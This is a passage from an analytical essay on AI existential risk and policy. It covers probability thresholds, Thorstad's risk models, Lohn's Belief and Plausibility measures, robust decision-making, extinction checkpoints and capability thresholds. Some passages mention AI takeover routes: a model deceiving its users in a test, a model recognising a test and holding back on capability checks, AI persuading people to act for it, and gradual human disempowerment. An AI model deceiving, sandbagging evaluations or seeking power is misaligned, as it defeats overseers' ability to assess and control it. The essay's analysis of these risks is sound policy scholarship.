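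The rule also works badly for repeated risks. The chance of dying on one short car journey is well under one in a million, so a driver who applied the rule to each journey would never wear a seat belt. Over a lifetime of driving, these risks can add up to around 1%. The driver could avoid this problem by applying the rule to her whole life instead of to each journey, but then she needs a principled way to decide which choices to group together.

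### Are the probabilities of AI catastrophe tiny?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) defends the principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection, since someone could block almost any project by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. But he considers the objection irrelevant to AI, "where claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny".

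Price is right about nearly all the published figures. Even LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, is a risk people routinely insure against. If someone's p(doom) is 10%, neither extinction nor survival is an extreme outcome that the repaired rule would ignore. Reducing the risk by 1 in 100 million then counts in full, as long as the long future Bostrom describes is itself reasonably likely if humanity survives. With Price's reply, Bostrom's argument therefore works even for people who ignore improbable outcomes.

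Price's reply doesn't protect the argument from people who ignore small chances of making a difference. A donation that lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million will almost certainly change nothing, whether p(doom) is 10% or 0.001%. But ignoring small chances is harder to defend when many people act together. Suppose ten million donors could each lower the risk by one in a billion. Each might dismiss her own contribution as negligible, although together they would lower the risk by one percentage point. A government that taxed all ten million to fund the same work would be deciding whether to make the whole one-point cut, which is not tiny. Price's reply is therefore more convincing for large public programmes than for a single donor.

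The word "claimed" also matters, because the mugger could claim a 10% chance of keeping his promise. Price answers that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. This distinguishes AI researchers from muggers, but the reply is only as strong as the evidence that the researchers' expertise extends to estimating the risk.

### Why a high risk can make safety less valuable

David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, grants Bostrom's ethics and the use of expected value for the sake of argument. He objects to the arithmetic. His *High risk, low reward* begins with a model in which every century of human life has the same value v and every century carries the same risk of extinction r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

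v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + ... = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth only 4 centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of extinction this century falls by f × r. If humanity survives the century, it gets that century plus the expected value of everything afterwards, which is v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The benefit is therefore

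f × r × v/r = f × v.

Because the risk r cancels out, halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk prevents extinction in 10% of cases, each time saving a future worth 5 centuries, while halving a 2% risk prevents it in only 1% of cases but saves a future worth 50 centuries. Removing all of this century's risk adds only one century.

Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Removing one point is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is a twentieth of a century's value when r is 20% and half a century's value when r is 2%. People who cite a high p(doom) to show that preventing extinction is astronomically important may therefore be weakening their own argument. But one point may be much easier to remove from a risk of 20% than from a risk of 2%.

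A fraction of a century's value is still large. If ten billion people live in each century, removing 1% of this century's risk is worth 100 million lives. Thorstad's result undermines the claim that safety work is worth astronomically more than other good causes, but it barely affects the case based on people alive today.

Assuming that later centuries are worth more than earlier ones raises the model's estimate of the value of reducing risk. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, as a multiple of the present century's value.

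| Value of the Nth century | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows with N | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Grows with N² | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Grows with N³ | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth with N³ might describe a civilisation that settles the galaxy in every direction at once. Faster growth makes safety more valuable, but it also makes a high risk more damaging, because the most valuable centuries are the ones humanity is least likely to reach. (If value grew by 25% or more every century for ever, a risk of 20% could not keep the total finite. Thorstad considers endless growth of this kind implausible.)

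### Errors in published calculations

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to calculations by Bostrom and others. One mistake is to confuse the risk in a single century with the cumulative risk over all centuries. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries. It would need to keep the risk below about 2 in a million in every century to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years.

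Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives exist only if humanity lasts the full billion years, so his small cut has to be a cut in the cumulative risk. Nobody alive today can do much about the risk in the year 500,000,000. Thorstad's formula shows what happens if the cut applies only to this century. Bostrom's scenario has a billion lives per century, so at a constant risk of 20% the benefit is

10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ ÷ 0.2 = 50 lives,

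instead of 100 million.

The second mistake is to ignore the dangers that remain after one has been reduced. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 what the world would gain by spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. In their most favourable case, saving a year of life costs 12.5 cents. They assumed that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years. Thorstad instead assumes a total risk of 20% a century from all causes, which raises the cost to $50, or to $250 if the spending reduces only this century's biological risk. The best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100. The same correction applies to AI safety, because people saved from a hostile AI could still die in a nuclear war.

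Thorstad's third complaint is that these calculations use the number of people a planet could support instead of the number likely to be born. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere. If they settle at 1.66 children per woman, one projection gives 20 to 30 billion future births in total, less than a hundred-thousandth of Bostrom's figure.

This objection is weaker than the other two. A 1% chance that the projection is wrong and 10¹⁶ people will live still gives an expected 10¹⁴ lives, thousands of times the projected number. Thorstad accepts that long-range population forecasts are uncertain and that computer minds designed to multiply might fill the available space more readily than humans do.

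### The time of perils

Bostrom's defenders can reply that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a dangerous period between acquiring powerful technology and learning to control it. If humanity is in such a time of perils, surviving it would secure a very long future.

Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is now worth

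f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S,

where S is the value of the safe future. The first term is less than one century, so any astronomical value has to come from the second. The next table, based on figures in *High risk, low reward*, gives the value in centuries of removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20%.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
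|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Safety is therefore extremely valuable only if the danger passes quickly and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares two patients who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and should do almost anything to survive until Monday. The other will be safe only after a year, which she has practically no chance of surviving, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

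Under the formula, whether a high p(doom) helps Bostrom's case also depends on how long the danger lasts. The factor r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ rises with r only until r reaches 1/N. If all the danger falls in this century, the same proportional cut in risk is always more valuable when the risk is higher. If the danger lasts for ten centuries, the cut becomes less valuable as the risk rises above 10% a century.

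A p(doom) alone can't show that the risk will later fall. The usual reason for expecting a high risk now is that technology has become more destructive, and future technology will presumably be more destructive still. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect safety anyway. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains why wisdom would reduce the risk a thousandfold. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 this century, and a superintelligence that could conquer the Earth could probably reach settlers on Mars too.

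The most developed argument is Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, which assumes that rich people gain little from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend an increasing share of their income on safety. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas AI and engineered diseases become more dangerous through technical progress. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the expense to others.

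Thorstad sets aside the most important argument here, that AI itself could end the time of perils. A superintelligence with good goals might prevent wars, engineered diseases and the creation of hostile AI. The danger would then come mainly from a single transition, so it would be wrong to model the risk as constant in every century. But a system able to stop every future catastrophe would need enormous power over people. If its goals were bad, it could become a permanent dictatorship, which many people count as doom.

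Nobody has to be convinced that the danger will pass for the possibility to matter. Suppose someone gives only a 1% chance that the risk falls to almost nothing after this century, allowing Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people to live. Then a cut of 1 in 100 million in this century's risk is worth

0.01 × 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 1 million lives,

and the 50 lives from the constant-risk model hardly affect the total. The chance of a safe future would have to be below about 1 in 2 million for those 50 lives to matter more. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that the danger will pass, but they don't justify that much confidence that it won't. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on a probability for which there is even less evidence than for p(doom), and anyone who wants to use expected value here has to supply one.

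## How can governments decide without a reliable probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using p(doom) in policy partly on democratic grounds. A gambler can ignore the odds for the Kentucky Derby, but nobody can opt out of a law. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts AI because of a forecast therefore depends on the forecaster for an explanation to give the public. If a ministry bans freely downloadable models, for example, telling a woman who built her business on one that a panel's median estimate of the risk was 10% doesn't explain why she should bear the loss.

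The argument assumes that forecasters have no good explanation for their estimates, for the reasons the two critics give about reference classes, theories and track records. It is strongest against bans and weaker against paying for safety research, since taxpayers already fund many things that some of them consider pointless.

A government can also impose a contested belief on people by leaving others free to act. If a town lets a factory store explosives beside a school, parents can reasonably reject the belief that this is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the parents should first produce evidence of danger. That is easy for explosives, but neither side has much evidence about superintelligence, and the principle alone doesn't show why governments should then favor AI developers over the people they might endanger.

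### Doing nothing is also a choice

Uncertainty about the risk cuts both ways, as readers of the essay objected. Defenders of forecasting add that a government that does nothing still acts as though the risk were small. The valuation of $3.4 quadrillion for all American lives shows how small. A $100 billion programme that would halve the risk of extinction pays for itself if

p(doom) × 0.5 × $3.4 quadrillion > $100 billion, so p(doom) > 1 in 17,000.

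A government that accepted those figures and still refused to pay would be acting as if the risk were below 1 in 17,000, and it would owe the public an explanation of that number too. But it might have refused because it doubted that the programme would halve the risk. Nobody can therefore infer a government's p(doom) from its inaction alone, because the decision also depends on how well it expects the programme to work.

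Price argues more generally that the probabilities used in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that experts have to derive them from qualitative judgments. He sees no alternative to using such rough estimates when a choice can't be avoided.

Rough numbers can be useful. On Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Newspapers were still printing confident predictions that Russia wouldn't invade. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this example, because the forecasters had troop movements to study and everyone soon learned the outcome.

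In their preface to the October 2026 republication in AI as Normal Technology, they make clear that they don't oppose forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and considers its work extremely valuable. The two don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead, and they don't expect AI safety advocates to stop using percentages. They want policymakers to recognise that a p(doom), unlike almost every other quantitative forecast policymakers encounter, doesn't come from a validated model or method.

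In a follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept expected-value reasoning about some catastrophes. A 2019 report from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. For most countries, adequate preparation would have cost $1–2 per person per year. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should have paid, and they credit effective altruists with championing the cause. They reject the same reasoning for existential risk from AI, and see AI as amplifying existing dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks.

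Past pandemics give that distinction some basis, but a disease designed with the help of AI falls between the two cases. History shows how diseases spread but provides little evidence of how often AI will help someone make one. Pandemics also show that a credible estimate may not be enough. At least eleven high-level panels have recommended better preparation since 2009, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations.

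### Separating randomness from ignorance

A government could ask experts for something more informative than a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single number mixes randomness, such as not knowing which way a die will land, with ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its sides. He thinks our uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. One in three of the sides you have seen has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling one. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the true chance could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6. Lohn calls the lower figure the Belief in a star, which measures the evidence for it, and the higher figure its Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the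 evidence against it from 1.

To apply this to AI, he asks each expert for three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, and probability = C ÷ (C + N).

An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance (I = 0) has a p(doom) of 25%, and so does an expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. The first thinks she has all the evidence she needs and that most of it points to safety, while the second admits to knowing almost nothing. A minister who heard only "25%" from both would miss this difference, which might well affect whether she funded more research.

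Lohn also shows that people with very different probabilities could have the same Belief. He uses probabilities of 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project, slightly further apart than the medians of 0.12% and 20%. Both groups could have a Belief of 0.0005 if the sceptics had far more evidence against catastrophe. Their dispute would then be about the case for safety, and new scenarios of how AI might kill everyone would be irrelevant to it. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups thought this, since nobody asked them.

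Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose two experts have independent evidence, and one assigns a Belief of 15% to catastrophe while the other assigns 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance rather than evidence of safety, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, or 32%, which is higher than either expert's own.

Now suppose each expert assigns the remaining weight to certainty that no catastrophe will happen. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves a Belief of 0.03 in catastrophe. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03 ÷ 0.71 = 0.042. Lohn also works out a mixed case, in which an analyst treats each expert as 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% to ignorance.

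| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two percentages can therefore produce Beliefs that differ tenfold. Both rules also require independent evidence, but AI researchers have mostly read the same papers. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests a kind of averaging called logarithmic pooling, which gives a Belief of 0.052 in the mixed case.

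Lohn concedes that no rule is always right, and that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% certain of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 1%. Dempster's rule discards every combination of diagnoses that disagree, so it gives the tumour 100%.

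Lohn also accepts that Belief and Plausibility are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts may be worse at estimating them because they have had less practice. He defends them mainly as a clearer way to think and talk about risk. He recommends that officials keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it.

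Those questions are worth asking, but a high Plausibility is a poor guide to policy. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce alarmingly high Plausibilities and lead to more aggressive action. The same ignorance also gives a high Plausibility to the claim that AI will prevent a catastrophe, and to the claim that a clumsy ban will cause one.

His method doesn't help with unclear concepts either, and he sets aside the question of how much destruction counts as catastrophic. If one side of the die has a mark that some people call a star and others call an asterisk, looking at the remaining sides won't settle how many stars the die has.

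### When a range gives two answers

Imprecise probability is a simpler way to express ignorance. A government that can't defend 1% or 10% could say the risk is between 0.1% and 10%. But it then needs a rule for making decisions with a range, and sensible rules can lead to different decisions.

In an invented example, a government thinks there is a 0.1% to 10% chance that AI will cause a disaster costing £10 trillion. It can allow AI development to continue or pause it. A pause costs £600 billion in lost benefits and, for simplicity, removes the risk completely.

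| Option | Expected loss if the risk is 0.1% | Expected loss if the risk is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | £10 billion | £1,000 billion | £400 billion |
| Pause | £600 billion | £600 billion | £590 billion |

A cautious government might choose the option with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. It would pause development, since its expected loss would then be £600 billion, compared with £1,000 billion if it allowed development. Another government might want to avoid a choice that looks bad in hindsight, and so try to minimise its largest possible regret. Regret is the difference between an option's expected loss and that of the best option at the same level of risk. If the risk is 10%, allowing development costs £400 billion more than pausing. If the risk is 0.1%, pausing costs £590 billion more than allowing development. This government would therefore allow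 development.

The worst-case rule depends heavily on the top of the range, so one very alarmed adviser could decide the policy by raising that figure. Under the regret rule, adding a third option can change the ranking of the first two. Some philosophers would call both choices permissible here, because allowing is better if the risk is below 6% and pausing is better if it is above. That view doesn't help the minister choose between them.

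A range also can't make an unclear question clear. Ruth's p(doom) was 2% if "doom" meant extinction by 2100 and 20% if it meant any existential catastrophe. Reporting "2–20%" would make her sound unsure about the future, when the two numbers differ because they use different definitions of "doom".

### Policies that do well enough

Without a reliable probability, a government may do better to look for a policy that works acceptably across many possible futures, even if it is never the best in any of them. Robust decision-making, a method associated with the RAND Corporation, is one way to find such a policy. Analysts start with possible policies instead of a forecast. They test each policy against many futures, find the conditions in which it fails badly, and revise it.

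Suppose the government could require safeguards that cost £100 billion and reduce the risk by two-fifths. The expected loss is then £106 billion if the risk is 0.1% and £700 billion if it is 10%. Within that range, safeguards are at most £100 billion worse than the best option, while unrestricted development can be £400 billion worse and a pause £590 billion worse. People whose risk estimates differ by a factor of a hundred could all accept this policy. The worst-case rule still favours the pause, because its highest expected loss is £600 billion, compared with £700 billion for safeguards.

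Governments may be able to defend some policies without an estimate of p(doom). Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, look for agreement between Narayanan and Kapoor's position and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Their recommendations include keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, requiring companies to be open about their models, and having independent auditors check them. These measures would also guard against dangers that don't depend on superintelligence, such as a faulty AI running a power grid.

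Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader asked whether such policies should also have to help if the risk is high. Without that requirement, a policy might be far too weak. For example, free cybersecurity training for hospitals would be worthwhile in almost any future, but it would do little to reassure someone who expects an AI takeover.

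The government also has to decide how wide the range should be. In the invented example, safeguards have the smallest maximum regret if the top of the range is between about 5% and 18%. If the top is lower, the regret rule favours allowing development freely, and if it is higher, the rule favours a pause. Robust decision-making therefore doesn't end the argument about probability, but people no longer have to settle whether the figure is 7% or 12%.

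Governments can take some precautions without precise definitions. Ministers could require a human operator at a nuclear power station without defining superintelligence, but to ban superintelligence they would need a definition or some measurable substitute.

### How low should the bar be?

Price thinks people who dismiss AI catastrophe are asking for too much certainty. He draws a comparison with the Space Shuttle *Challenger* disaster of January 1986, in which the shuttle exploded after launch and all seven crew members died. The night before, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, had warned that rubber seals called O-rings might fail in the cold. One NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice to delay. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers.

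NASA's managers told the inquiry into the Challenger disaster that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the space shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle had flown only 24 times before the disaster, so its safe record was consistent with both figures. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which was far closer to the engineers' rough estimate than to the managers' target.

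With AI, eight billion people are at risk instead of seven people, so Price thinks the acceptable risk should be much lower. As a very crude upper limit, he suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, which is about one serious accident per 10 million flights. A one-in-10-million chance of killing everyone on Earth would still mean 800 expected deaths. That limit is also a thousand times lower than LeCun's limit of 0.01%.

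A standard this strict can justify taking the risk seriously, but it isn't a sensible way to decide when to allow AI. Nobody could show that a new kind of system has less than a 1-in-10-million chance of causing extinction, so the standard would forbid development for as long as anyone could describe a possible disaster. The engineers had identified a specific fault and had an easy remedy, which was to wait for warmer weather. AI has no equally clear fault, and a long delay could have serious downsides. Price acknowledges that the link between the experts and the danger is less direct for AI, and that no institution was responsible for the decision about AI in the way NASA was responsible for the launch.

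He also observes that institutions set their standards of proof according to which mistake is worse. Emergency doctors admit many people with harmless chest pains to avoid missing a heart attack. Criminal courts acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting an innocent one. Price wants governments to treat AI risk as the doctors treat chest pain, while Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification is closer to the standard of a court. Governments can use both standards. A few suspicious test results could be enough to order an inspection but far from enough to close a company.

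Price's principle requires only a reason to think that the risk is above the bar, not a precise estimate. It doesn't need an exact definition of superintelligence either, because extinction is clearly a very large loss. But someone still has to judge whether a proposed mechanism makes sense. An engineer could explain how cold stiffens rubber. Müller and Cannon doubt that the corresponding explanation for AI uses "intelligence" in the same sense throughout, and setting a low bar doesn't resolve that objection.

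### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Governments can also watch for developments that would have to come before a catastrophe. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely and describe several "checkpoints" on the way to it. They begin by noting that species have driven others to extinction by competing with them for resources, hunting or over-consuming them, or changing their environment.

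They argue that AI can't yet do any of these on its own. It depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so it would need fully automated mines, shipping, power stations and factories before it could do without us. It couldn't kill people on a large scale unless somebody gave it weapons. Each step towards a fully automated economy or autonomous weapons of mass destruction would be a warning sign and a chance for people to intervene.

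This approach largely avoids having to define superintelligence, which Richards and colleagues call "a fraught exercise". An inspector can find out whether a chip factory still needs workers without a theory of intelligence. But it can be unclear when a checkpoint has been reached. A factory might need 10,000 workers one year, 500 a few years later and then 20, with no obvious moment to raise the alarm. By the time it needs only 20, the country might also depend on its chips.

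The list could also miss a route that no species has taken before. An AI might not need robots if it could persuade people to act for it. Richards and colleagues reply that society should prepare for this by fighting existing manipulation and scams, much as companies train their staff to recognise phishing emails. That would help against ordinary fraud, but it is unclear whether it would help against a system that argues better than the best lawyers.

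Their approach does save attention, which they point out is limited. A government can set aside most of the danger from superintelligence until a warning sign appears, but this works only if the sign appears early enough. Someone who expects AI to behave well until it can take over will doubt that the sign will come in time, so the disagreement about probability becomes a disagreement about how much warning there will be.

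### Failure modes without scores

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces paths to disaster without estimating their likelihood. In one, an AI system starts to behave dangerously or somebody misuses it. It does real damage, the damage spreads, and people fail to stop it. Civilisation then suffers a catastrophe, and efforts to preserve or rebuild it fail. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one doesn't support the rest. For example, a test in which a model deceives its users isn't evidence about whether survivors could grow food after a collapse.

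These steps resemble Carlsmith's premises but have no percentages, so nobody can multiply them into a misleading total. Governments can also use the steps to choose policies, since blocking any essential step blocks the path. A government could require companies to be able to shut down a misbehaving system, or store seeds and spare transformers in case a shutdown fails. The stores would also be useful after a pandemic or a solar storm.

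But a list of failures doesn't show which one to prevent first. Engineers who analyse how a braking system can fail usually score each fault for severity, frequency and ease of detection. Sienicki and Sienicki assign no such scores. A minister who could fund either the shutdown rules or the seed store, but not both, would have to guess how often each would matter, even if she never wrote the guess down.

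The method clarifies some concepts but not others. Sienicki and Sienicki separate extinction from irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and note that disempowerment could happen gradually as people delegate more decisions to AI. They define it as the permanent loss of "meaningful influence" over civilisation's long-term course. But people who disagree about whether an unused veto is a form of control will also disagree about whether it is meaningful influence.

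They also describe a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

gap = AI's capabilities − people's capacity to control them.

They concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is only shorthand. It draws attention to whether oversight is keeping up, but a government couldn't use it to set a limit.

### Scenarios and science fiction

Scenario planners write several detailed and very different stories about the future and ask how a plan would fare in each, without having to say how likely the stories are. Harford thinks the mainframe makers who carefully forecast demand for computing should have thrown away their graphs and "hired a science-fiction writer". A story about a family with a computer in every room might have made them question their main product.

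A government could test a licensing scheme in the same way. Suppose it plans to license only the ten companies with the largest data centres. In one story, progress continues to require enormous computing power, so the scheme covers every developer of powerful models. In another, a student finds a way to train powerful models with little computing power and posts it online, and almost everyone who can then train one falls outside the scheme. The planners can see that they should prepare for the second story without knowing its probability.

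Scenario planning deals with unclear concepts better than the other methods do, because the writer has to spell them out. To write about "loss of control", she has to describe who gives an order, which system ignores it, and why nobody can switch the system off. If she can't write a plausible scene, the concept may be confused, or she may lack imagination. Readers who disagree about whether the ending counts as doom can also see what they disagree about.

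The vividness that makes stories useful can also mislead. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters thought a diplomatic break was more likely when it was paired with an invasion of Poland, and ministers who have just read a gripping account of an AI takeover may make the same mistake. Scenarios also don't show how much to spend on each danger. Harford does think forecasts can support useful decisions where there is plenty of data, as with traffic or the weather.

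### Capability thresholds

AI developers use more formal checkpoints. They name a dangerous capability, test each new model for it, and set out stricter precautions for models that have it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a "High" and a "Critical" level for skill at cyberattacks. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI first treated a model as High in February, as a precaution. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use Astra's full cyber capabilities.

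None of these decisions required a p(doom) estimate. A threshold also makes the concept more concrete, because it is easier to test whether a model can break into a well-defended network than whether it is a superintelligence.

Capability thresholds still require judgment. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, but to check the conclusion, an outsider would need to know how much help counts as crossing the threshold. Anthropic decides that, and it has a commercial interest in the model.

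A threshold for hacking or weapons is also based on what a model can do, which isn't the same as what it will do. A model might score low because it lacks the ability or because it recognises the test and holds back. Developers would have to rule out the second explanation before relying on a low score, which again raises the disputed question of whether AI systems have goals of their own.

Thresholds also matter only if crossing one has consequences. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. A government could make a threshold binding on every company, which would remove that reason not to pause. The government would have to justify where it set the threshold, and people with different p(doom)s would set it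 in different places. But it could show a company the test results for the company's own model, which is closer to the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor demand than a survey median is.
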